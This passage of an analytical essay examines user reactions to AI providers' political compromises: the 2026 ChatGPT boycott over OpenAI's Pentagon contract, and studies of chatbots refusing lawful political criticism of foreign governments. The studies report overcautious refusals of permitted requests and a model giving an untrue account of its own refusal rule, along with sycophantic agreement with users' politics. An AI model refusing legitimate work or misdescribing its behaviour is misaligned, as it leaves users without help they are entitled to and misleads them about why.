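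The spread of the bids would matter more than their average. If everyone would pay $2 for uncensored answers and switching cost the equivalent of $1, every informed user would leave. If one user in twenty would pay $40 and the rest nothing, the average would still be $2, but the provider would lose only 5% of its users.

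## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT after its Pentagon contract

At the end of February 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT in protest at a contract between its maker, OpenAI, and the Pentagon. Hours before OpenAI announced the contract, the government punished Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, for insisting on limits to military use of its models. Several firms tracked what users did next, providing data on how people react when they think a provider has given in to a government.

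The dispute was about how the military may use AI models, not about the political content of their answers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits, and it did not ask either company to make its chatbot refuse, slant or omit anything, as a state-imposed value restriction would. ChatGPT subscribers had no reason to expect different answers after the contract, so the boycott shows how users might react to political censorship only by analogy.

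### From the Pentagon's demand to OpenAI's contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

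On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

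Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

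The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quoted part of the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that it could enforce them better than Anthropic because its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own filters and with its own staff involved.

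### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She struck down the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

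On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts.

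### What 295% means

The most widely repeated figure about the boycott comes from the tracking firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

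Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, and without it nobody can tell how many users ChatGPT lost. The share of users lost to the boycott is roughly

normal daily uninstall rate × proportional increase × number of days

A 295% increase in daily uninstalls could mean a small or a much larger loss of users, depending on the normal uninstall rate. In a hypothetical example, if 100 million Americans had the app and 50,000 of them (0.05%) deleted it on a normal day, a 295% increase would bring the day's uninstalls to 197,500. The boycott would account for 147,500 of those, or about 0.15% of users. Four days at three times the normal rate would lead to 400,000 extra uninstalls, or 0.4% of users. If the normal rate were ten times as high, the loss over those four days would be 4%.

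Deleting an app also doesn't close the user's account. They can still log in on the website, and a subscription may continue until they cancel it separately.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Rank in Apple's US App Store after the weekend | 2nd | 1st |

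*American app figures, each compared with the day before. Source: Lee.*

Some of the sharp fall in ChatGPT's daily users may be the usual weekend drop. Daily users were down only 2% from the previous week. Website visits were 17% lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, but that difference may also partly reflect the weekend. Claude's gains are more convincing because its use rose over the same weekend. On Monday 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

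Reviews changed even more than downloads. One-star ratings for ChatGPT rose by 775% on the Saturday, and the app received more than 5,000 of them on the Monday alone. A bad review takes little effort to write, so the reviews show that many people were angry but not how many stopped using ChatGPT.

Claude's rise is also weak evidence of how many users ChatGPT lost, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free active users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year. Even if all the added users had come from ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 1% of its audience.

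### QuitGPT and its other causes

QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of the protest, started in January, before OpenAI had the new contract. It claims 2.5 million signatures. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, compares that with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. The signers would be about 0.3% of them. A signature is only a pledge, and some signers may never have cancelled anything.

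Some users who left had objections besides the contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people on social media also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. For these users, the contract may have been the last of several grievances.

Claude had also been rising in the app rankings for other reasons. It ranked 124th in Apple's App Store on 28 January. In February, Anthropic released Claude 4.6 and ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude was 42nd before the advertisements and stayed in the top ten after them, though Sensor Tower's data put it more than 20 places below first on 22 February. By either account, Claude had made most of its climb before the dispute peaked.

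Uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled overnight, which the release of Claude 4.6 weeks earlier cannot easily explain. The daily figures are therefore good evidence that the contract drove people away. Figures for the whole of early 2026, such as the tripling of Anthropic's paying customers between January and April, reflect other causes as well as the boycott. Card records from the same period show that subscribers were still switching at an unusually high rate a month after a rival released a better model, so the effects of Claude 4.6 and the boycott would have overlapped in March.

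### The following months

In June, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest app ever to reach one billion monthly users. Its user numbers had risen 62% in a year, compared with 640% for Claude, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Any lasting damage from the boycott to ChatGPT's worldwide growth should have been visible by then. But ChatGPT could still have lost users in the United States, where the protest was strongest, and it might have grown faster without the boycott.

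In the same month, news broke that ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot users had fallen below half for the first time. A company's share can fall even while it gains users, if its rivals grow faster. Hale (2026), in *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, names Google's Gemini as the rival gaining on ChatGPT, rather than the app the boycotters had recommended.

ChatGPT's share had also been shrinking long before the contract. According to Alberto, its share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, or about two percentage points a month. Over that year Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. From that trend alone, one would have expected ChatGPT to keep losing share in the spring even without a boycott.

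Subscribers offer a better test than app users because OpenAI loses money when they leave. In the YipitData panel from the previous section, people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025 were less likely to keep ChatGPT than ChatGPT subscribers who did not pay for Claude. By the end of June, 24.7% of the people who had paid for both were paying only for Claude, and 5.0% were paying only for ChatGPT.

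That is a clear preference, but only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel had both services. If they had stayed with ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, OpenAI would have kept about 190 more of the panel's 43,296 subscribers, or 0.4%. Some of those 190 presumably left because Claude had become better. The panel also misses some cancellations, and it does not count people who first tried Claude during the boycott, the group of most interest here, as dual subscribers.

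### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract within three days. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only to the extent that existing law did. On 2 March, OpenAI published new wording that rules out intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It explicitly covers personal data bought from commercial brokers, such as location and browsing records, which Amodei had identified as the gap. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

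Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the change significantly improved the surveillance terms but did nothing about autonomous weapons, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The prohibition applies only to intentional surveillance and only "consistent with applicable laws", so its effect depends heavily on how the government interprets those laws. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply permitted all lawful use, according to the AI Incident Database. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it on 3 March.

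OpenAI clarified one of the disputed limits but kept the contract, and the Pentagon kept its right to use OpenAI's technology for any lawful purpose. Users who had quit ChatGPT to make OpenAI withdraw from military work did not get what they wanted.

It is hard to tell how much even this concession owed to users. Three groups were pressing OpenAI at the same time:

- Users were deleting the app, cancelling subscriptions and leaving bad reviews.
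- Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the researcher Aidan McLaughlin posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it".
- Lawyers and other outside critics were pointing out what the published wording would allow.

The Decoder attributes the contract changes to both the employees' questions and the cancellations. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon himself to rework the contract after the backlash. He first explained the changes in a message to his staff, admitting that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and then posted the message publicly. This suggests that he was at least as concerned about employees as about customers. A company that depends on a small number of researchers has reason to worry when they object in public.

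OpenAI's amendment fixed the particular loophole that the experts had identified, and the company could not have learned which clause to rewrite from cancelled subscriptions alone. Its researcher Noam Brown said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about surveillance that AI could make possible within the law, as TechRadar reported. Most likely the critics determined what OpenAI changed, while users and staff made it urgent. Since everything happened over one weekend, the evidence is not enough to separate their contributions any further.

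The Pentagon agreed to the amendment, so the concession carried an expected penalty (p × F in the provider's inequality) close to zero. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The amendment is evidence that public pressure can make a provider ask a government for better terms, but not that users can make a provider defy a government.

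Anthropic defied the government before the boycott began, and it attributed that decision to its founding purpose. Users rewarded the decision afterwards. Anthropic's executives may have expected some reward, but they could not have counted on reaching first place in the App Store.

### What refusal could have cost Anthropic

In court filings that The Standard summarised in March, Anthropic's executives said they expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and planned Pentagon contracts. A further part of its public-sector business, which they had expected to exceed half a billion dollars a year in 2026, depended on whether defence contractors cut ties with Anthropic. They thought the government's actions could reduce the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

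No one has published how much revenue Anthropic gained from the boycott. Lee reports that subscription revenue from Claude's app rose by 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, but again doesn't give the starting figure. One can instead work out how many new subscribers the company would have needed, since a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year.

| Revenue at risk | Amount | New subscribers needed |
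|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | $150 million | 625,000 |
| All public-sector business | $500 million | 2.1 million |
| Whole company, reading "multiple billions" as $2 billion | $2 billion | 8.3 million |

*Subscribers who would have to pay $20 a month for a full year to replace each amount. The amounts come from the executives' filings, as summarised by The Standard.*

A successful boycott seems able to reach the first number, though new Claude subscribers pay for only about half of their first year on average, which roughly doubles the number of subscribers needed. The last number is nearly a quarter of the 35 million individual subscribers that Alberto attributes to ChatGPT. Consumers could plausibly have made up for the lost Pentagon contracts, but not for the wider losses Anthropic feared.

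The executives had reason to present the damage as large because they were asking a judge to stop it, but some of it had already happened. More than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the situation with the Pentagon, and negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble. These customers also put market pressure on Anthropic, but in the government's favor. Businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), so their caution could easily outweigh consumers' enthusiasm.

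Judge Lin's order suspended the broadest penalties against Anthropic within a month, and demand for the company's models kept growing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's October filing for a share sale as showing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could afford to refuse more because of its business customers and the court order than because of people who had deleted ChatGPT.

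OpenAI had less money at stake from both the government and its users. Fortune put the value of its contract at up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same figure for an earlier Pentagon contract in June 2025. That is less than 1% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that Alberto says the company was targeting for 2026. About 830,000 subscribers would have had to leave for a year to cancel out the contract's value. Alberto assumes that 5% of ChatGPT's users in general are subscribers. If the same share of QuitGPT's signatories were, 125,000 paying customers took part, worth $30 million a year. Signatories may have been more likely than the average user to subscribe, but more than 30% of them would have had to be subscribers to match the contract.

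### Why leaving was so easy

Users rarely have such favourable conditions for punishing a provider. The President and the Defense Secretary announced the dispute on social media, and both companies published their positions, so users didn't have to detect slant or omissions in a model's answers. If OpenAI had quietly adjusted ChatGPT's political answers to satisfy a federal buyer, most subscribers would not have noticed.

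Claude was also a close substitute. It cost the same, had a free version, and was better than ChatGPT at some tasks. Its maker had just refused the demand that boycotters believed OpenAI had accepted. In the user's inequality, Δp and Q were near zero, and for programmers Q may have been negative. The government's ban applied to federal agencies and contractors, so ordinary Americans could still install Claude as freely as before.

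Moving to another assistant was also easy. Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing stored memories from other assistants, and people posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and switching to Claude. This reduced S, the switching cost, for the long-standing users who had the most history to lose. Alberto quotes Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, as arguing that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives.

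Competition let dissatisfied users switch from OpenAI to Anthropic in minutes, but it also helped the government, which replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within hours. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School complained to Fortune that AI companies could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon but instead let the administration play them off against one another. If no rival had been willing to sign, Hegseth could not have carried out his threat to go elsewhere.

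Later events made it less clear where boycotters should go. Several other companies signed Pentagon deals in the following months, including Google, whose Gemini was gaining many users who might otherwise have chosen ChatGPT. By June, TechSpot was citing reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The reported use did not breach either of the limits Anthropic had defended, but users who had left ChatGPT to avoid any company that worked for the American security services could not achieve that by switching to Anthropic or Google.

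## When models built elsewhere repeat a government's restrictions

People who quit ChatGPT over its Pentagon contract could move to Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic had openly taken different positions. Someone who wants to escape a political restriction likewise needs a rival provider that doesn't impose it. In China, the law requires every provider to apply the same restrictions. Even American models sometimes refuse to criticise foreign rulers who have no authority over the company or the user.

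When rivals partly share a restriction, switching recovers only part of what the user wanted. Suppose the present service refuses a share r₁ of the requests a user cares about, and the rival refuses a share r₂. The user then leaves when

V × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₁ > Δp + S + Q

V is the most the user would pay each month for uncensored answers, and the right-hand side adds up the extra price, the trouble of switching and the rival's weaknesses. If V is $3, the current service refuses 60% of the requests and the rival refuses 40%, switching is worth only $1 a month. If every rival refuses as often as the current service, switching is worth nothing, however many rivals there are.

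### Requests to criticise ten governments

Meta's Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts, reviews what the company allows on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust but had no part in its study of AI models. The study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), reports how ten models from six companies responded to seven requests in March 2026. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence against the authorities.

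The researchers made each request about a leader, an office, a ruling institution and the government in each of ten places, and repeated it five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

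*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) found that models refused to produce critical material in an average of 14% of cases for permissive places and 34% for restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45%. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model (company) | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
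| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

*Share of requests for a critical flyer or limerick that eight of the ten models refused, March 2026. Flyers and limericks that contained no criticism count as refusals. Source: Oversight Board.*

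The gap appeared only when the researchers asked for critical material. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and refused nearly all requests about violence.

Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it said its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", which was untrue. A user who believes this will think the refusal has nothing to do with Turkey, and may not look for a model that would write the flyer.

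The refusals only loosely match local speech laws. China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest refusal rates, according to CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes*. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, although Taiwan protects political speech and Turkey punishes it. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. For the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, the published breakdown for Taiwan contradicts the study's own totals, apparently because the rows are mislabelled. Perhaps the models respond to how dangerous or disputed a subject appears in their training text, since Taiwan's status is among the most disputed subjects in Chinese politics.

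The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only ten hand-picked places. The researchers estimate that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, but the confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27. They also tested the models through programming interfaces with the cloud companies' optional filters switched off, so a consumer app could refuse more often.

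The Oversight Board suggests the term "censorship-by-proxy" for such refusals, which extend a government's restrictions to people outside its territory. In its example, a group in Brisbane is planning a lawful protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia, and a chatbot may refuse to help with the flyer. The term applies whether or not anyone intended this result, and the researchers could not determine what caused the refusals. If no government asked for the refusal, it is not a state-imposed restriction in the strict sense, though the group still gets no help with its flyer.

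### What models learn from state media

A government can influence a foreign model without contacting its maker. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where governments publish a great deal for free and censors remove much of what contradicts it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China.

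The researchers first examined CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of the material by blocking those sites.

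Commercial models had evidently learned from similar text, since they correctly completed between 3% and 10% of phrases distinctive of state media when given the first half. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

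The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs, but in only about half when the question wasn't about China. The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English.

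None of these results is decisive alone, because AI companies keep their training data secret and people who write in Chinese may praise China for reasons other than propaganda. But the experiment with Llama 2 shows that the mechanism can work, and the other results are what one would expect if it does. When Messing, one of the seven researchers, repeated the main tests on current models, all of them still answered more favourably in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

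In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked seven Western models the same Chinese questions in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. They asked about 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents, ten times in each script in the winter of 2024–25. The answers in Simplified characters were more neutral overall. On the Uyghurs, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, while its answer in Traditional characters described camps, surveillance and genocide.

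However, the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850). Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, without which the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. The researchers also built a classifier to recognise text written under censorship, and it found significantly more such text in the Simplified answers of only four of the seven models. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also found that the gap between scripts varies with the task, and the way models split each script into tokens may account for part of it. Where censorship does affect these models, it seems to make their answers blander rather than make them refuse, and a bland answer gives the reader little reason to look elsewhere.

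Switching providers does little to avoid a slant that every company's model learned from the same web. A Chinese speaker might get a franker answer by asking the same chatbot in English, but not everyone can do that. The problem is probably worst in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available for training models in Uyghur.

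Developers could reduce the slant without knowing who wrote each document. In *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School suggests that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent sources.

### Caution and one policy for every country

State media explain the refusals to write flyers less well. The Oversight Board requested the flyers in English, where Chinese or Thai text should have the least influence. Models that refused also did not always favour the governments in question. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests to criticise the authorities in restrictive countries, even though it said no whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support them.

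Caution fits the evidence better. When the models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro refused most flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and nearly always cited the laws against insulting a monarch. A model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, as Claude's supposed rule about all political figures shows. But all six companies tell their users to obey local law, and a model trained to keep people out of trouble could easily learn to refuse flyers against the Thai king.

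That caution might prevent someone's arrest in Bangkok, but it protects nobody in Brisbane. The companies generally distribute one model worldwide, so behavior that makes sense for users in one country affects users everywhere, including people who use products that other companies build on the model. Social media companies have long been able to hide a post only in the country whose law forbids it. An AI company could similarly tell its model where the user is. That would help the group in Brisbane, but it would also mean deliberately enforcing the Thai government's rules on people in Thailand.

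An American company should lose little by removing the excess caution, because the expected penalty (p × F in the provider's inequality) is close to zero unless the company does a lot of business in the country concerned. Removing it is also feasible, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. Even a few complaints might therefore be enough, but providers may not get even those, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for material such as a flyer against the King of Cambodia.

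In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. Calvert notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. Because the policy targets secret intentions, it would be hard to apply to models that became cautious without anyone intending it.

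### Where models differ

Users can still gain a lot by switching models. Moving from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Grok 4 Fast would have removed every refusal to write the critical flyers and limericks in the Oversight Board's study. Moving to Claude Sonnet instead would have raised the refusal rate for restrictive countries from 35% to 59%, so users can't assume that an American model is freer for every purpose. The choice of model made an even bigger difference to opinions on China's own rulers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable in all 60 of its answers, and Grok in 2% of its 60.

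In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They asked the models to tell them about 2,371 political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations, and collected 156,486 answers. They counted refusals, error messages and stock replies as hard censorship. They counted an answer as soft censorship if it left out a contribution or a crime that most of the other models mentioned.

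All the models censored something, but mostly about figures from the provider's own country. Switching can therefore help a person who wants to know about a Chinese politician, because they can ask a model that isn't Chinese. However, the method identifies omissions by comparing models with each other, so it cannot detect a fact that nearly all of them leave out. Switching fails in that case.

The same assistant may also behave differently across languages. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Russian speakers who asked about Putin in Russian gained little from using an American product.

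Timoneda audited six systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about one of five topics, and then twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted the view of whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok agreed only with conservatives. All six were able to agree with users, as they did about pineapple on pizza, so any restraint on abortion was presumably a matter of policy.

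The audit shows that competition hasn't pushed these companies towards one way of handling politics. It is weaker evidence about government restrictions, since no government is known to have pressed the companies on any of the topics tested. The differences between the assistants also may not last. Grok 3 agreed with liberal users about abortion but Grok 4.3 did not, so someone who chooses an assistant for its politics may have to check again after every update.

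### The same request about China and elsewhere

The comparisons so far don't show whether Chinese models are particularly protective of China or just cautious about politics in general. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They set each in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

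| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

*Share of requests in English that the models explicitly refused, by setting. Source: Liu and colleagues.*

Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same. Pan and Xu had found that Chinese models refuse more political questions than American ones, and this experiment shows that the same model also changes its behaviour when the subject is China. These findings still don't prove that regulation is the cause.

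The American models also refused only when the request concerned China, with one or two exceptions. By the formula above, a user who moved from the Chinese group to the American one would recover about 73% of V, the benefit of an unrestricted model, for requests of this kind ((86.1 − 22.9) ÷ 86.1).

Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests for help expressing an opinion and 59.7% of requests for help organising other people. They refused 53.7% of organising requests even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The pattern is also hard to attribute to customers' tastes, since customers who support the government would have no reason to want an assistant that refuses to help them organise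 a rally for it.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused outright less often and evaded more often. Evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels, made up 23% of the political answers, compared with 2% in English. The people most affected by the restriction are therefore less likely to learn about it from a plain refusal.

### Providers, values and access

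Value pluralism requires a range of values among the models available to users, which a large number of companies does not guarantee. China has hundreds of registered AI services, but all must follow the same political rules. A single company can supply some range of values, as Google does with two Gemini models that treat the Thai king differently.

Users must also be able to reach the alternatives. China's firewall blocks foreign chatbots, and Anthropic, for its own reasons, does not offer Claude to Chinese customers. Language can be a barrier too, as it is for Russian speakers who ask Google's chatbot about Putin. People also cannot choose a product they don't know about, and most American AI users had not heard of DeepSeek by June 2026.

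Noels and colleagues conclude that the public needs models from more countries and with more varied ideologies. If each provider mainly protects its own country's politicians, models from different countries will have different gaps, and a person who consults several can fill most of them. A national developer may also correct a slant that the large companies overlook. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law has suppressed one side of subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web text no longer reflects what Russians think. Some people will disagree with the makers' choices, but the model adds a set of values that was missing from the market.

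The same results also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose two countries each have one national model, and each model hides its own government's corruption but reports the other's. Someone who can use both models learns about the corruption in both governments. If people can use only their own country's model, they learn about the foreign corruption but not the corruption they could do something about, even though the number of providers and the range of values are the same.

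China is close to the second case. Most other countries are closer to the first, since their citizens can use American and Chinese models as well as any national one. Whether a new national model adds to pluralism thus depends mainly on whether its government leaves the others available. It also depends on the local press, because a model that learns mostly from one language will absorb a lot of state media if the government controls most of what people publish in it. The government can also press the model's developer for further restrictions later.

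### What users might reward

If governments left the market alone, providers would still offer only the values that users reward. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an open question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was mentioned by 49%, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. Some wanted guardrails, while others rejected them, occasionally calling them censorship. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

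User demand for truthfulness may not push providers away from censorship, because the respondents meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A reader who regards official statements as the most authoritative source could find a censored answer truthful. Truthfulness is also hard for customers to check, so a provider gains little by offering it.

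Agreement is much easier to notice. GPT tends to adopt each user's view on abortion, which may please nearly everyone but gives each of them only one view. Still, people seem to want more from an adviser than flattery. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. In 40% of cases, participants preferred the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured recommendation eight percentage points less often. This preference weakened when they imagined letting the AI act for them, and they chose no adviser 38% of the time, compared with 12% when they only wanted advice.

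These dilemmas were about jobs and friendships, so they are weak evidence about politics. They do suggest that a model could disagree with its users without losing them if it reasoned from values they recognised, though a skilled propagandist could use the same technique.

None of these studies asked whether people want an assistant that is loyal to their country. The nearest evidence is from Russian news sites, where nearly half of readers leaned towards the government's framing of Ukraine. Where many users share that preference, a provider could lose customers by becoming more candid. The provider's inequality then becomes

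N × a × (l − g) × m > p × F

Among users who notice the restriction, g is the share who would leave if the provider removed it. If 10% of these users would leave because of the restriction and 12% would leave if it were removed, the left-hand side is negative, so the provider keeps the restriction even if the government stops asking for it.

This applies to a company with one product. That company or a competitor could sell a second version to the dissatisfied minority. Suppose 5% of a service's 10 million users want a more candid model and each brings in a margin of $20 a year. Together they would bring in $10 million a year, which would probably pay for an altered open-weight model if the government allowed it. Users would then have a real choice of values, but most might choose the model that agreed with them, as American newspaper readers did with papers. Many people already use several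 assistants, but they use them for different tasks and have little reason to ask more than one the same political question.
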